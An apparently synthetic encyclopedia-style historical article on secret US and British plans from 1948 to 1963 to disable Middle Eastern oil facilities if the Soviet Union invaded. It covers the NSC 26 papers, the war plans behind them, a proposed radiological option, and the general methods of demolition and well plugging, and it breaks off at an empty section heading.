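# US and British plans to destroy Middle Eastern oil facilities if the Soviet Union invaded, 1948–1963

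## Why Western planners expected to lose the oil fields

Between 1948 and 1963 the United States and Britain kept secret plans to put the Middle Eastern oil industry out of action if the Soviet Union invaded the region. Oil company staff, soldiers or aircraft would have disabled refineries, pumps and pipelines, burned or removed fuel stocks, and plugged wells in Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Iran and the small states along the Persian Gulf. Planners used the term "denial" for making oil, fuel stocks and facilities unusable before an enemy captures them. American officials set out the policy in August 1948 in *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East*, usually known as NSC 26. It was a paper of the National Security Council, the committee in which the president settles foreign and military policy with the departments concerned.

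The policy arose because, by 1948, military planners in Washington and London thought a Soviet army would probably overrun most of the oil fields in the opening months of a war, and they had few forces to send that could stop it.

### Who owned the oil in 1948

Foreign companies produced nearly all of the region's oil under concessions, which were contracts that let a company find, produce and sell a country's oil in return for paying the host government a royalty on what it produced. A concession typically covered a very large area and ran for decades. Saudi Arabia's main concession dated from 1933 and ran for sixty years, while Kuwait's dated from 1934 and ran for seventy-five. The company paid for and ran the wells, pipelines and refineries, but it held them on terms that the host government had granted and might one day dispute.

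Ownership and political control did not line up neatly, as the position in 1948 shows.

| Country | Operating company | Owners | Legal status of the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco) | American: Standard Oil of California and Texaco, joined in December 1948 by Standard Oil of New Jersey and Socony-Vacuum | Independent kingdom |
| Bahrain | Bahrain Petroleum Company | American: Standard Oil of California and Texaco | Sheikhdom under British protection; agreements of 1880 and 1892 |
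| Kuwait | Kuwait Oil Company | Half British (Anglo-Iranian), half American (Gulf Oil) | Sheikhdom under British protection; agreement of 1899 |
| Qatar | Petroleum Development (Qatar) | The same international group as in Iraq | Sheikhdom under British protection; treaty of 1916 |
| Iraq | Iraq Petroleum Company | British, Anglo-Dutch, French and American interests with just under a quarter each; the financier Calouste Gulbenkian with 5 per cent | Independent kingdom since 1932; a treaty of 1930 gave Britain air bases |
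| Iran | Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (until Iran nationalized its oil in 1951) | British; the British government held a majority of the shares | Independent monarchy |

In its account of the denial plans, the news site IranWire describes Britain as governing Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain and controlling the oil industries of Iraq and Iran. This is roughly right, although the sheikhs ran most of their own internal affairs while Britain handled their foreign relations, and British shareholders held well under half of the Iraqi company. Planners in Washington could therefore work with American companies and a friendly king in Saudi Arabia, but they needed the British for almost anything elsewhere.

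### Iran in 1946 and Berlin in 1948

The Soviet Union had already occupied Iran once, together with Britain, in August 1941. Both countries promised to leave within six months of the war's end. The Soviet army stayed past the deadline of 2 March 1946, while Moscow supported Azeri and Kurdish separatists in the north-west (Gasiorowski 2018, *The US stay-behind operation in Iran, 1948-1953*). The crisis eased in April. According to a memo by Yemel'yanov (1946), the state security minister of Soviet Azerbaijan, the two governments agreed that the troops would leave, a joint Soviet-Iranian company would look for oil, and Iran would carry out reforms in its Azerbaijani province. The last troops left in May. Iranian forces later crushed the separatists, and in 1947 Iran's parliament refused to approve the oil company.

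Moscow gained neither the province nor the oil, but the episode left American officers with a lasting worry about Iran's location. In October 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior American military committee, called Iran an area of "major strategic interest" because it lay between the Soviet Union and the Gulf oil fields and because bombers based there could reach Soviet oil and industry. Large Soviet forces were stationed just north of the border. By mid-1947, Gasiorowski writes, military planners had concluded that the United States could not give Iran enough help to resist an invasion. In January 1948 the National Security Council told the Joint Chiefs to plan the destruction of the region's oil facilities.

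Tensions in Europe then rose. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In March General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, cabled that war might come "with dramatic suddenness". According to Steury, in *Origins of CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991*, Clay apparently meant only to urge caution in Central Europe, but the cable caused considerable alarm in Washington. In June the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The United States had already cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in mid-1945 to about 1.5 million in mid-1947.

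*U.S. Objectives With Respect to the USSR To Counter Soviet Threats*, a 1948 National Security Council paper whose conclusions President Harry Truman approved that November, estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. According to a footnote, this estimate described only Soviet capability. It did not account for Western counter-action or assess Moscow's intentions.

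British officers had reached much the same view of the oil a year earlier. In *Middle East* (1947), a brief for talks in Washington, the Joint Planning Staff, which drafted plans for the British Chiefs of Staff, admitted that Britain had to try to defend its Middle Eastern oil but could not be certain of succeeding. The vital area was Egypt, which had the air bases, ports and manpower. The planners meant to defend it along a line through southern Syria and northern Palestine, more than a thousand kilometres west of the Gulf. They thought the line could hold, given early reinforcement and Arab cooperation. But even if it held, the Iranian, Iraqi and Gulf fields would be outside it, and the planners advised building up stocks in Britain and finding oil in less exposed places.

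Planners put Egypt before the oil in large part because they needed its airfields, according to *Fighting World War Three from the Middle East* (Cohen, 1997), a study of the Allied contingency plans. The Middle East Quarterly's review of the book, *Fighting World War III from the Middle East* (1997), says that American and British strategists thought Western Europe indefensible and meant to answer an attack with conventional and atomic bombing. Their bombers were improved models from the Second World War and had to fly from bases fairly close to their targets. If Soviet air power made Britain unusable as a base, the bombers would need the airfields around Cairo and the Suez Canal, so troops sent to the Middle East would have guarded those airfields first.

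Britain had even fewer forces available to defend the Gulf sheikhdoms. India had become independent in August 1947, and Britain could no longer count on sending troops to the Gulf from there or from Iraq. Chiefs of Staff Committee papers from August to October 1948 cover protection against internal disturbances and tribal raids from Saudi Arabia, and include a proposal to fly troops in when needed. Such measures would have done little against a Soviet army.

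### What the American war plans allowed for

*The U.S. Navy and the Problem of Oil in a Future War* (Rosenberg, 1976) traces American planning through the files of the Joint Chiefs and the Navy. American planners began preparing for a possible war with the Soviet Union in late 1945, and from mid-1946 they worked through a series of regional studies code-named Pincher. The overall plan was to attack mainly in western Eurasia, stay on the defensive in the Far East and bomb Soviet targets as heavily as possible.

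The Pincher study of the Persian Gulf, finished in late 1946, assumed that the Soviet Union would take Iraq and Iran, leaving Bahrain and the Arabian shore opposite. The planners thought that holding this area would need a major effort at the outset, and that retaking it would probably need a greater one. The Navy's members concluded that if the United States would need Gulf oil within a reasonable time, it should hold Bahrain island as a base for recovering the rest. The Army and Army Air Force members would not agree without further analysis. The area was attractive because of its oil resources, which a companion logistics report estimated at between 25.5 and 50.5 billion barrels, compared with proven American reserves of 21.5 billion.

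In February 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved JCS 1741, a hundred-page study of how badly the United States would need Middle Eastern oil in a major war. Their staff had been working on it since May 1946. JCS 1741 assumed a five-year war, from 1947 to 1951, and predicted that military demand for oil would be nearly double that of the Second World War, largely because jet aircraft burn so much kerosene. It concluded that output from the United States and American-controlled fields abroad, including those in the Middle East, would eventually fall short of military and civilian needs, even with a big programme of drilling and refinery building.

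They reached this result by assuming, optimistically, that the enemy would destroy or capture no oil and that the United States would not have to supply its allies. Stockpiling could reduce or eliminate the deficit, but losing the Middle East early in the war would cancel the gain. They recommended importing as much Middle Eastern oil as possible in peacetime and saving the safer reserves at home and in South America for war. This was sensible in itself, but it would make the Western economies depend more on fields that their own planners expected to lose.

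The Joint Chiefs showed little response to the report. Rosenberg suggests this was because the Army and the Army Air Force were preparing a plan to defeat the Soviet Union with atomic weapons in six months, which would not require a long-term oil policy. Naval officers doubted the plan would work. Captain George Anderson, who had worked on Pincher, thought oil was so essential that a conventional war would end in stalemate as both sides ran down their reserves. Captain Thomas Kelly, who had directed the first draft of the oil study, toured the region in September 1947 and complained afterward that the United States was "playing right into Russia's hands" by depending on a source that the Russians could destroy quickly and easily. He wanted carrier groups to visit the Gulf and forces ready to reach it within hours.

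In the spring and summer of 1948, with Berlin in crisis, the Joint Chiefs considered two short-range emergency plans. Under both, planners expected a Soviet offensive to go first for the Middle Eastern oil, and to overrun all or nearly all of the Middle East, the eastern Mediterranean and Western Europe. The plans differed in where the Americans would keep a foothold:

- Halfmoon, which the Chiefs approved for planning purposes in May 1948, called for a base in the Cairo-Suez area. Bombers would use it first, and later it would support operations to win back the Gulf oil.
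- Frolic assumed the loss of the Mediterranean sea route. It called for a bomber base near Karachi and a main operating base at Casablanca, and it put off any attempt to regain the oil until towards the end of the second year of war. The Navy opposed it strongly, and the Chiefs never approved it.

Truman then set a ceiling of $14.4 billion on military spending for fiscal year 1950. By Rosenberg's account, only the $21.4 billion that the Joint Chiefs had proposed would have paid for a strategy resembling Halfmoon or Frolic. A compromise at $16.9 billion would have paid for defending the Mediterranean only as far east as Tunisia. At $14.4 billion, the United States would give up almost all of the Mediterranean and leave Cairo and Suez to the British, and the plan allowed for a British retreat to Khartoum. The largest share of the money went to the Air Force and its atomic offensive.

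The United States could not afford to hold even Western Europe at the start of a general war, so it was not going to hold the Gulf. Condit (1996), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949*, the Chiefs' official history, blames an economy-minded president and Congress for the strategy of conceding Western Europe at the start.

### The Marine battalion

Throughout this period the Navy maintained one small operation, which was the first American scheme for denial. In July 1947 Fleet Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Chief of Naval Operations, listed tentative tasks for an emergency. One was to occupy and defend Bahrain with forces that included a Marine battalion from the Pacific. The aim at that stage was to save oil. In December the Navy permanently added a reinforced Marine battalion to its Mediterranean fleet. Early in 1948 it set up a Persian Gulf task force, at first without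 ships of its own, to provide a visible American presence and coordinate tankers.

By mid-1948 the battalion's job had changed. Under both the Halfmoon and Frolic plans, the Marines in the Mediterranean would fly to the Bahrain area in naval transports and commandeered American airliners, help evacuate American citizens, and possibly "neutralize" the oil installations. Navy planners had insisted on keeping some way to deny the oil to the enemy, even if that meant destroying the fields. Rear Admiral Walter Boone, who handled strategic plans for the Navy, called denying Gulf oil to the Russians an essential strategic requirement.

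A fleet operation plan of November 1948 set out how the scattered companies would leave their ships, which airfields they would use and what supplies they would carry. It also widened the Marines' mission to include guarding the area against sabotage and protecting Americans from the local population if relations with the Arabs broke down. This was a large mission for one battalion, probably around a thousand men, arriving by air at the start of a world war.

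Rear Admiral Harold Martin, who took a carrier group to the Gulf in March 1948, proposed a different plan that was closer to what followed. Under a secret agreement, the oil companies would build airfields, roads, docks, camouflaged command posts and gun emplacements, and the Navy would hide the cost in its fuel purchases. Martin saw no serious obstacle on the companies' side and thought Washington should tell the Saudi king.

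On 24 January 1950, the Joint Chiefs removed the Gulf deployment from Offtackle, their current war plan, and from their other emergency plans. The battalion would stay available for the Mediterranean. They gave no reasons, but Rosenberg guesses that they were influenced by a still tighter budget for 1951, the growing weight of the new Atlantic alliance in American strategy, and the Soviet atomic bomb, first tested in August 1949. Papers from later in 1950 fit that explanation. Preparing for talks with the British in October, the Joint Chiefs said that losing the Middle East early in a war would not in itself be fatal, although victory would require recapturing it.

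Rosenberg treated the January decision as the end of the denial plans. He was writing in 1976, nine years before an archivist mistakenly released the first of the denial papers, so he could not have known that a second scheme, run through the oil companies, had already been official policy for a year when the decision was made. Dropping the Marines removed the only American troops assigned to destroy the oil facilities and left the task to people already in the area.

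Officials still had some hope of holding part of the oil. In November 1951, Walmsley told State Department colleagues in *Relative Cost of Insuring Availability of Certain Middle East Oil Facilities* that the Council's senior staff had asked for two studies. The Defense Department would estimate the forces needed to keep oil flowing from Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, but not from Kuwait, Iraq or Iran. The mobilization office would estimate the cost of replacing that oil. Officials had already been planning for its loss or destruction for more than three years when the staff requested the studies.

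### Was a Soviet invasion likely?

American intelligence officers at the time mostly did not expect a Soviet attack. On 30 March 1948, after Clay's cable, a joint committee from the CIA, the State Department and the armed services estimated that the Soviet Union would not resort to direct military action that year. In August, with Berlin under blockade, the committee judged that the possibility had risen slightly. In April 1949 it called a deliberate attack that year improbable and found no conclusive evidence of preparations for one. Steury reprints all three estimates.

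A fourth paper in the same collection deals with the conquest of Europe and the Near East. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from it, but the other services agreed that the prospect of conquering these regions would not tempt Moscow. They expected significant gains to take two or three years even if the West made peace, and they thought the Soviet Union would lack the resources to defend what it had taken if the war went on. In reaching this view, the committee simply assumed that the oil companies would wreck much of the Near Eastern oil plant before they left. A note by the Joint Intelligence Committee in London records that British intelligence, commenting on the economic appendix, agreed that the Soviet oil position "would be tight".

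Two historians go further and think the fear itself was misconceived. Ervand Abrahamian, a historian of Iran, told IranWire that from 1921 onwards Moscow apparently cared little about the region, provided the West kept its bases out of Iran. In his view, American and British officials had adopted a "harebrained premise" that the Soviet Union was running out of oil and needed Iran's. In *Oil Scarcity Ideology in US National Security Policy, 1909-1980*, Stern (2012) finds that government geologists repeatedly forecast that American oil would soon run out, and that each time, before the forecast failed, officials concluded that some rival was about to seize what was left. The rival was Britain after the First World War and the Soviet Union after the Second.

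Stern's argument fits the mood of 1947 better than it fits the calculations in JCS 1741. James Forrestal, the Navy secretary, believed that American reserves could not fuel another war. But JCS 1741 is mainly about how much oil a wartime economy could pump and refine each year, and that amount can fall short of demand even when plenty of oil remains in the ground.

Abrahamian's claim about Soviet indifference seems too strong. The abstract of *Stalin's final hope to secure a Soviet foothold in Iran's government* describes repeated attempts to get into Iranian politics and oil between 1943 and 1953. But the methods it mentions are political and commercial ones, namely a friendly party, a seat in government and an oil contract. The best direct evidence of Stalin's thinking is Stalin (1946), *Letter, I. V. Stalin to Cde. Pishevari*, which explained the withdrawal of Soviet troops to the leader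 of the Azerbaijani separatists. He argued that keeping troops in Iran gave the British and Americans an excuse to keep theirs in Egypt, Greece, China and elsewhere, and that the sensible course now was to "extract concessions" from the Iranian prime minister. Stalin was soothing a client he had just abandoned, so the letter can't be taken entirely at face value. Even so, it reads as if he was an opportunist who had considered holding ground by force and decided against it.

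People closer to the border were more worried. John Waller, a CIA officer in Iran in those years, recalled that officials in the northern provinces expected a Soviet invasion and were unsure only when it would come. His recollection, quoted on the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, is good evidence of local fears but rather weak evidence of Soviet plans. Malcolm Byrne of the Archive told IranWire that the threat strategists saw was real, and cited Iran, Czechoslovakia and Berlin.

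For the denial plans, though, the likelihood of a deliberate Soviet grab for oil may matter less than the argument suggests. The National Security Council also thought in November 1948 that Moscow was probably not planning an attack. It worried more about a war that neither side intended, starting from an incident between troops or a misjudged threat. Once such a war had begun, the Red Army would have had a strong reason to move south, whatever the state of Soviet oil reserves. The Joint Planning Staff had called the Middle East by far the best base for attacking Soviet oil production, and the Joint Chiefs valued Iran for much the same purpose. Abrahamian's own exception, Western bases in Iran, covers part of this case. To protect the wells at Baku from American bombers, Soviet forces would have wanted to take the airfields to the south, and they would have passed through the oil fields on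 the way.

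## What NSC 26 and NSC 26/2 ordered

American officials went through four papers before they had a denial policy to put to President Truman. The first, SANACC 398/4, came from the State-Army-Navy-Air Force Coordinating Committee. The National Security Council asked its staff to comment on the paper, and they wrote a replacement with advice from the State Department, the armed services, the CIA and the National Security Resources Board, which planned wartime mobilization. Sidney Souers, the Council's executive secretary, circulated the replacement as NSC 26 on 19 August 1948. He offered it as an alternative to the committee's paper but did not explain what was wrong with the original.

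The Secretary of State then recommended changes in NSC 26/1, which the National Archives' list of declassified directives, *The National Security Council partial waiver attachment*, dates to 10 November 1948. The staff rewrote the conclusions to match and on 30 December circulated the National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948), known as NSC 26/2. The Council adopted it in the first week of January 1949, and it became government policy on 10 January, according to the State Department's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953).

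The August paper, NSC 26, was ten pages long. The staff kept only its conclusions in the six-page NSC 26/2, so the version Truman approved omits the reasoning behind the orders and the remarks on international law and compensation.

### The argument for planning ahead

The National Security Council staff started from the Joint Chiefs' view that the Allies could not expect to hold the oil. If the Allies left the fields and refineries working, the Soviet army could fuel its forces with captured oil. Destroying the refineries, storage tanks, pipelines and loading facilities would prevent this, even if every well stayed open.

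Plugging the wells with cement was meant to preserve the oil for after the war, when the planners assumed the West would hold the fields, whereas demolition above ground was meant to keep it from the enemy during the war. The staff feared that a Soviet army might set fire to open wells when the Allies drove it out, and that the uncontrolled flow of oil and gas would then deplete the reserves. Because plugging served a separate purpose, the State Department could later downgrade it without giving up on denying the oil to the Soviets.

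Neither job would succeed without preparation. The fields did not have enough demolition material or plugging equipment, nobody had trained the crews, and nobody had settled who would give the order. The staff thought that with people and materials in place, demolition would take a few hours and plugging would take one to two months.

The last step in the argument was that preparation committed the United States to nothing. "At relatively little cost", the government would gain the ability to destroy the oil facilities, which it need use only as a last resort. Each field was to be judged separately, and could be destroyed only if there was no reasonable probability of keeping it out of enemy hands.

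The staff gave several reasons for holding back until then:

- Plugging and demolition might create the impression that the United States meant to abandon the Middle East.
- Abandoning the region at the start of a war would have a serious effect on people in Africa, Asia and Europe, and in the Soviet Union itself.
- The Western economies and armed forces needed the oil.
- The United States had no legal right to destroy a friendly country's resources in peacetime without its consent.

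Given the forecast that the fields would fall, most of this argument is hard to fault, but the claim about cost is weak. It seems to cover explosives, cement and training, but not what would happen if someone discovered the plan. The staff saw that demolition might look like abandonment, but they treated this as a reason to delay it. A leaked plan could have created the same impression years before any war, while the Americans still wanted the host governments' cooperation.

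The last-resort rule also conflicted with the month needed to plug a field's wells. If the Secretary of State waited until the field was clearly lost, there would probably not be enough time. The staff's answer was to plug as many wells as possible once the decision came.

### Who had to do what

NSC 26/2 contained one firm instruction to destroy anything, and it concerned Saudi Arabia. Before an enemy occupied the Saudi fields, the Americans should remove or destroy the refinery, the other surface facilities, the stocks and the equipment, or enough of them to make the rest unusable. The work fell to five parties:

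- The Secretary of State coordinated the programme and, with the Secretary of Defense, would open secret high-level talks with the British. NSC 26 also let the Secretary order the destruction in Saudi Arabia, delegate that power, and decide whether to seek a host government's consent. NSC 26/2 seems to have kept these provisions, since the State Department reported on the same subjects under its fourth and fifth paragraphs.
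- The oil companies would help draw up the plans and form an organization to carry them out. NSC 26 called for American employees as far as practicable, under a chief and a deputy whom the company would appoint. The companies would also place demolition materials in the fields, in amounts that would not arouse suspicion, and the government would help to obtain them if necessary.
- An American officer at Dhahran, where Aramco had its field headquarters, would check that the organization was adequate and trained and that the materials had arrived.
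- American forces stationed in Saudi Arabia would help to prepare or carry out the plans, as far as their main mission allowed.
- The British would discuss a common plan for the places where they controlled foreign relations or owned all or part of the operating company. NSC 26/2 set them no task beyond the talks.

The State Department ran what was essentially a wartime demolition project through private companies. The staff chose the companies because they already had people in the oil fields who knew how to disable the facilities and protect the underground reserves. The staff wanted to approach only "a few key officials" in each firm.

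Kansas City Star reporters Everly and Crumpley (1996) describe in *Truman OK'd sabotage plot* how a State Department official briefed Parker Hart on the plan in a quiet corner of a Washington club in the spring of 1949. Hart, a Foreign Service officer, had just accepted the job of consul general in Dhahran. He had a special telephone line to Washington for the oil programme, and talked to Aramco's top executives about plugging the wells and disabling the refinery. The State Department formally assigned the duty to the consul general only in June 1952, after Hart had left, so the early arrangement may have been informal.

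Work on the other orders was slow too. In 1953 the State Department reported that American commanders at the Dhahran airfield knew about the plans, but it still had no firm estimate of how much help they could give. It dated the start of discussions with the British to October 1950, twenty-one months after Truman approved the policy. But Everly and Crumpley cite American records of earlier contact, in which British officials described their own planning in July and August 1950. Those records are also evidence against the view of D. C. Watt, the official historian of the British military, who told the reporters he had never heard of the plan and doubted that Britain would have agreed to it.

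NSC 26/2 called for destroying the Saudi oil facilities only as a last resort, before an enemy occupied the fields. Aramco could in principle have kept pumping for some time after Soviet troops crossed into Iran. For the British areas, the document ordered talks. Steve Everly's June 2016 Politico article, reposted as *maybe they should have just done it* (2016), describes NSC 26/2 more broadly, as a plan for American and British companies to destroy or sideline the region's oil at the start of a Soviet offensive.

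### What the State Department changed

In its covering note to NSC 26/2, the staff attributed the changes in the conclusions to the Secretary of State's recommendations. Some of the changes were small, but together they shifted the plan's focus from oil fields to equipment and fuel.

| Subject | NSC 26, August 1948 | NSC 26/2, December 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Demolition and abandonment of facilities and fields | Removal and demolition of facilities, equipment and supplies |
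| Surface plant | Destroy all of it, or enough to make it inoperable | Remove or destroy it, along with stocks and equipment, or enough to make them unusable |
| Wells | Plug them "to the extent practicable" | Study plugging further, without delaying the other work |
| Materials in the fields | Supplies for demolition and plugging, in amounts normal for an oil field or in additions that would not arouse suspicion | Supplies for demolition, in amounts that would not arouse suspicion |
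| Officer at Dhahran | Check organization, training and materials; make sure the company's chief hears of any threat to the fields | Check organization, training and materials |
| Radiological measures | No provision | Study whether they are feasible |

The new title dropped the word "abandonment". In the oil industry, abandoning a well means plugging it properly and leaving it, and the staff had to define the term in the second paragraph of NSC 26. Officials who worried about appearing to abandon the Middle East probably welcomed the change.

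The largest change from NSC 26 to NSC 26/2 was in the treatment of well plugging, which moved to the last paragraph as a subject for study. NSC 26/2 cites only "practical difficulties", but it is fairly clear from the August estimates that the main one was time, since plugging would take weeks and the Soviet army might arrive sooner. The change allowed planning for the destruction of surface facilities to go ahead at once. Everly and Crumpley describe the approved plan as plugging wells across the Middle East and then blowing up the refineries. Their description is closer to NSC 26 than to NSC 26/2, the text Truman approved.

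The demotion did not last. The Council issued NSC 26/3 in June 1950 and NSC 26/4 that August, and the State Department later reported on both under the heading of well plugging. By early 1953 there were plugging plans for Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Kuwait. By the end of that year a draft successor, the National Security Council's *Statement of Policy*, had reversed the earlier priorities and put conserving the oil ahead of denying it.

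Adding removal gave the companies a less destructive choice. If a refinery depends on a few parts that are hard to replace, a crew can disable it by removing them, and the owner can reinstall them after the war. The reference to stocks was needed because the conclusions of NSC 26 covered the refinery and other surface facilities but did not mention the fuel inside them. Refined fuel is the only thing in an oil field that an advancing army can use the same day. British planners made this point to the Americans in 1952, when they put refined stocks and intact refineries at the top of their target list for Iraq.

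The State Department's reasons for dropping the other two items are less clear. It may have cut the reference to normal oil-field quantities because the phrase suited cement, which drillers buy anyway, better than bulk explosives. Removing the duty to pass on warnings seems a mistake, because the company's chief would have needed early news of a Soviet advance more than almost anything else the government could supply. However, the Secretary of State's representative could presumably have provided that news without a written order.

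### The radiological option

In its final paragraph, NSC 26/2 also directed the Secretary of State to study "other means including radiological measures" for denying the fields to an enemy. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Everly and Crumpley describe pellets or particles, possibly including reactor waste, that could make an area uninhabitable for a few days to many years. Charles Ziegler, a physicist who had reviewed secret reports on the experiments, told them that the designers wanted "an instant Chernobyl".

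Radiological contamination offered oil planners a way to keep people away from wells and machinery without damaging them, and it might not have needed crews to spend weeks pouring cement. Radiological weapons also had serious backing in the late 1940s. The defense secretary briefed Truman on the weapons programme in 1949, and tests began that October at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the military used cluster bombs to scatter radioactive particles. The Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* lists munition tests at Dugway from 1949 to 1952, and field tests of decontamination and construction from 1950 to 1952.

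The Dugway tests were part of a general weapons programme that was under way when the State Department needed an alternative to plugging. Nothing in these accounts ties the tests to the oil plan in particular. Dan Guttman, who directed the staff of a federal committee on Cold War radiation experiments, told Everly and Crumpley only that the oil plan came "right in the middle" of the period when officials were considering radiological warfare.

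According to the reporters, crews could not transport or deliver the weapon's pellets without exposing themselves to radiation, and gusts of wind made the pellets hard to spread evenly. Both problems would have been serious in eastern Arabia. Someone would have had to store the pellets near the fields or fly them in at the start of a war, and an uneven spread over open desert would have left gaps through which an enemy could reach the wells.

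The CIA raised a different objection in a 1950 feasibility study, quoted in Brookings' *Expect Hussein to target oil fields*. The agency accepted that radiation could stop an enemy from using the oil fields, but not from forcing "expendable Arabs" into the contaminated area to open the well heads and drain the reservoirs. Contamination might therefore have worked as denial and still failed to protect the oil underground, which was the purpose of plugging the wells. In this passage, the CIA was weighing the loss of oil, not the harm to the people forced into the area.

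The wide range in how long the contamination could last suggests another difficulty. The Soviet army could have waited out contamination that faded within days, but contamination that lasted for years would also have kept the Allies from using the fields after recapturing them. The planners would have needed a material that lasted about as long as the occupation, and they could not know how long that would be.

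Few people outside Washington seem to have known about the radiological idea. Hart, who ran the Dhahran part of the programme until August 1951, told Everly and Crumpley that he had never heard the word "radiological" during his time in the Foreign Service. When the State Department reported in 1953 on the paragraph that had ordered the study, it discussed only plugging wells.

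## Disabling refineries and plugging wells: methods and time needed

The plans required people in the oil fields to plug the wells and carry out surface denial, which meant disabling the refineries, pumps, pipelines and tanks above ground and getting rid of the fuel. NSC 26, a paper by the National Security Council staff, allowed a few hours for surface denial and 30 to 60 days for plugging. A crew could therefore leave surface denial until an invasion was well under way, but not plugging. Most of the later technical arguments follow from this difference.

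### Selective demolition

American planners at first meant to remove or destroy everything above ground that an enemy could use. According to the State Department, by early 1953 they had narrowed the plan to targets whose loss would leave a plant unusable, and beyond the enemy's ability to repair, for 6 to 12 months. The department said they had also selected priority targets for "crash conditions", when there would be no time for the full programme.

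In selective demolition, crews destroy the parts that are hardest to replace and leave the rest of the plant standing. George Prussing, the CIA officer who worked on the plans with the oil companies, described the Saudi version to British officials in May 1951 (Everly 2016, *The Top-Secret Cold War Plan to Keep Soviet Hands Off Middle Eastern Oil*). The crews would start with the fuel stocks and key refinery components, and would also wreck trucks, railway cars, generators and drilling rigs. A later plan for the Trans-Arabian Pipeline, which ran from the Saudi fields to the Mediterranean, called for destroying only certain valves in its pumps.

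Aramco's staff filled binders with photographs, diagrams and instructions. Aramco and the Bahrain company wrote their plans in enough detail for people without technical knowledge to carry them out. This was sensible because nobody knew which employees would still be there if the order came, or how many would agree to take part.

Planners meant to spare most of the plant so that production could restart quickly after the war. The State Department reported that they had coordinated denial with military plans for repairing the facilities once the Allies had recaptured them. Working target by target also gave commanders some flexibility. At talks in London in September 1952, American and British officials agreed that crews might not need to destroy everything at once and could vary the sequence to suit the military situation. Whoever gave the orders would then have to know what was technically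 possible, so the officials wanted an oil expert on hand wherever the orders were given.

The State Department gave no calculation for the figure of 6 to 12 months. British planners who considered attacking Soviet refineries early in the Second World War had similarly assumed that an effectively destroyed refinery would take at least nine months to repair. But the Americans expected a similar delay from breaking only a limited number of parts. This seems plausible if the Soviet Union could neither make the parts nor take them from another plant, but rather optimistic otherwise.

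Even disabling a refinery for a full year might not have been enough. Frolic, the unapproved American war plan of 1948, put off any attempt to retake the oil until late in the second year of the war. If Soviet engineers had repaired a refinery in twelve months, they could have run it for most of another year before any such attempt.

### The British case for total destruction

British plans aimed to destroy refineries, power houses, pump stations and oil transport facilities outright. The Foreign Office set out the plans for Iraq in a statement for the 1952 talks, which the State Department attached to its report. The targets were the bulk oil stocks and installations at Kirkuk, Alwand, Khanaqin and stations K2 and K3. Staff at Kirkuk would pump oil away down the pipeline for as long as they could, while demolition parties destroyed the line in stages.

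Officials had earlier discussed spoiling the fuel or "recycling" it, which probably meant pumping it back underground. The British rejected both methods because the stocks were large and time was short. They also rejected flamethrowers, which the Americans expected to use widely. In trials in Egypt, incendiary grenades supplied by the United States did little damage to machinery or packed petrol, and the British settled on their army's standard explosives.

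The British plans did not provide for restarting the plant. The Foreign Office believed that an enemy retreating from Iraq would destroy whatever was left of the installations, so it saw no point in sparing anything. According to Everly, George Weber, a young member of the National Security Council staff, raised a similar objection to selective demolition in the American plans in 1956, because the Soviets would probably destroy the facilities completely when they had to withdraw.

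If this forecast was right, selective demolition gained the owners nothing and left the enemy a plant that was easier to repair. But the forecast concerned a retreat that might be a year or two away, and it could be wrong. If crews spared most of a refinery and the enemy later blew it up, the owners would be no worse off than under the British plan, whereas if crews levelled a refinery that the enemy would have left standing, the owners would have to build a new one. Selective demolition therefore looks like the better choice where crews had enough time and skill, provided that the enemy could not get the missing parts.

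In Iraq the British might have lacked both the time and the knowledge to disable facilities selectively. They counted on about a day at each target, and picking out the few components that matter in a power house probably takes more knowledge of it than wrecking the whole thing.

The Americans later moved closer to the British approach. By the summer of 1953, Aramco had stopped planning in the field. According to the National Security Council's *Seventh Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953), officials could no longer assume that the Saudi plans were up to date, or that enough trained technicians remained to carry them out. The State Department wanted the Defense Department to prepare less selective plans that could work at short notice.

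That December, the National Security Council's *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War* (1953), a draft policy known as NSC 176, kept selective demolition as the preferred method. If crews could not carry it out, the armed forces would destroy the surface facilities with whatever means they had. The draft also covered equipment for road building, construction and drilling water wells, which would have been useful to an army crossing the desert.

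### What plugging a well involved

To plug a well, a crew had to move a derrick over it and set a concrete block inside. NSC 26 acknowledged that the well could never produce oil again. But the block would preserve the reservoir by holding the oil and gas at their own level until someone drilled a new well. Crews would have had to do this across a whole field with a limited number of derricks, which probably accounts for most of the 30 to 60 days.

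The staff feared that a retreating Soviet army might set fire to open wells. Such a fire would burn oil and could also reduce the underground pressure that drives oil up a well. If a field loses pressure too fast, much of its oil can remain stuck in the rock.

The worry was reasonable, as events in Kuwait later showed. In February 1991 the Iraqi army set fire to 750 wells as American-led forces drove it out. Everly and Crumpley drew the parallel with Kuwait when they reported on the denial plan five years later. The fires show that a retreating army can burn wells on a very large scale, though they don't prove that Soviet commanders would have done the same in the 1950s.

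Plugging also had a precedent in Bahrain, where a wartime denial scheme had put wells out of use. The Bahrain Petroleum Company asked to restore these wells in letters from the second half of 1943, held in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 28/1 K III Defence of oil field & refinery*. The library's summary describes the wells as "temporarily decommissioned", so the method was probably easier to reverse than the permanent block in NSC 26.

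Later estimates were shorter. Everly, describing a 1953 policy review, says plugging would take a week or more. By then extra cementing equipment had reached Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. L. T. Weathers, a former Army engineer who coordinated the plan for Aramco, told Everly and Crumpley that the company's engineers had worked out a way to plug wells with concrete slurry. The extra equipment or the slurry method might explain the difference, or the shorter figure may refer to a smaller job than plugging a whole field.

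### The British objection to plugging

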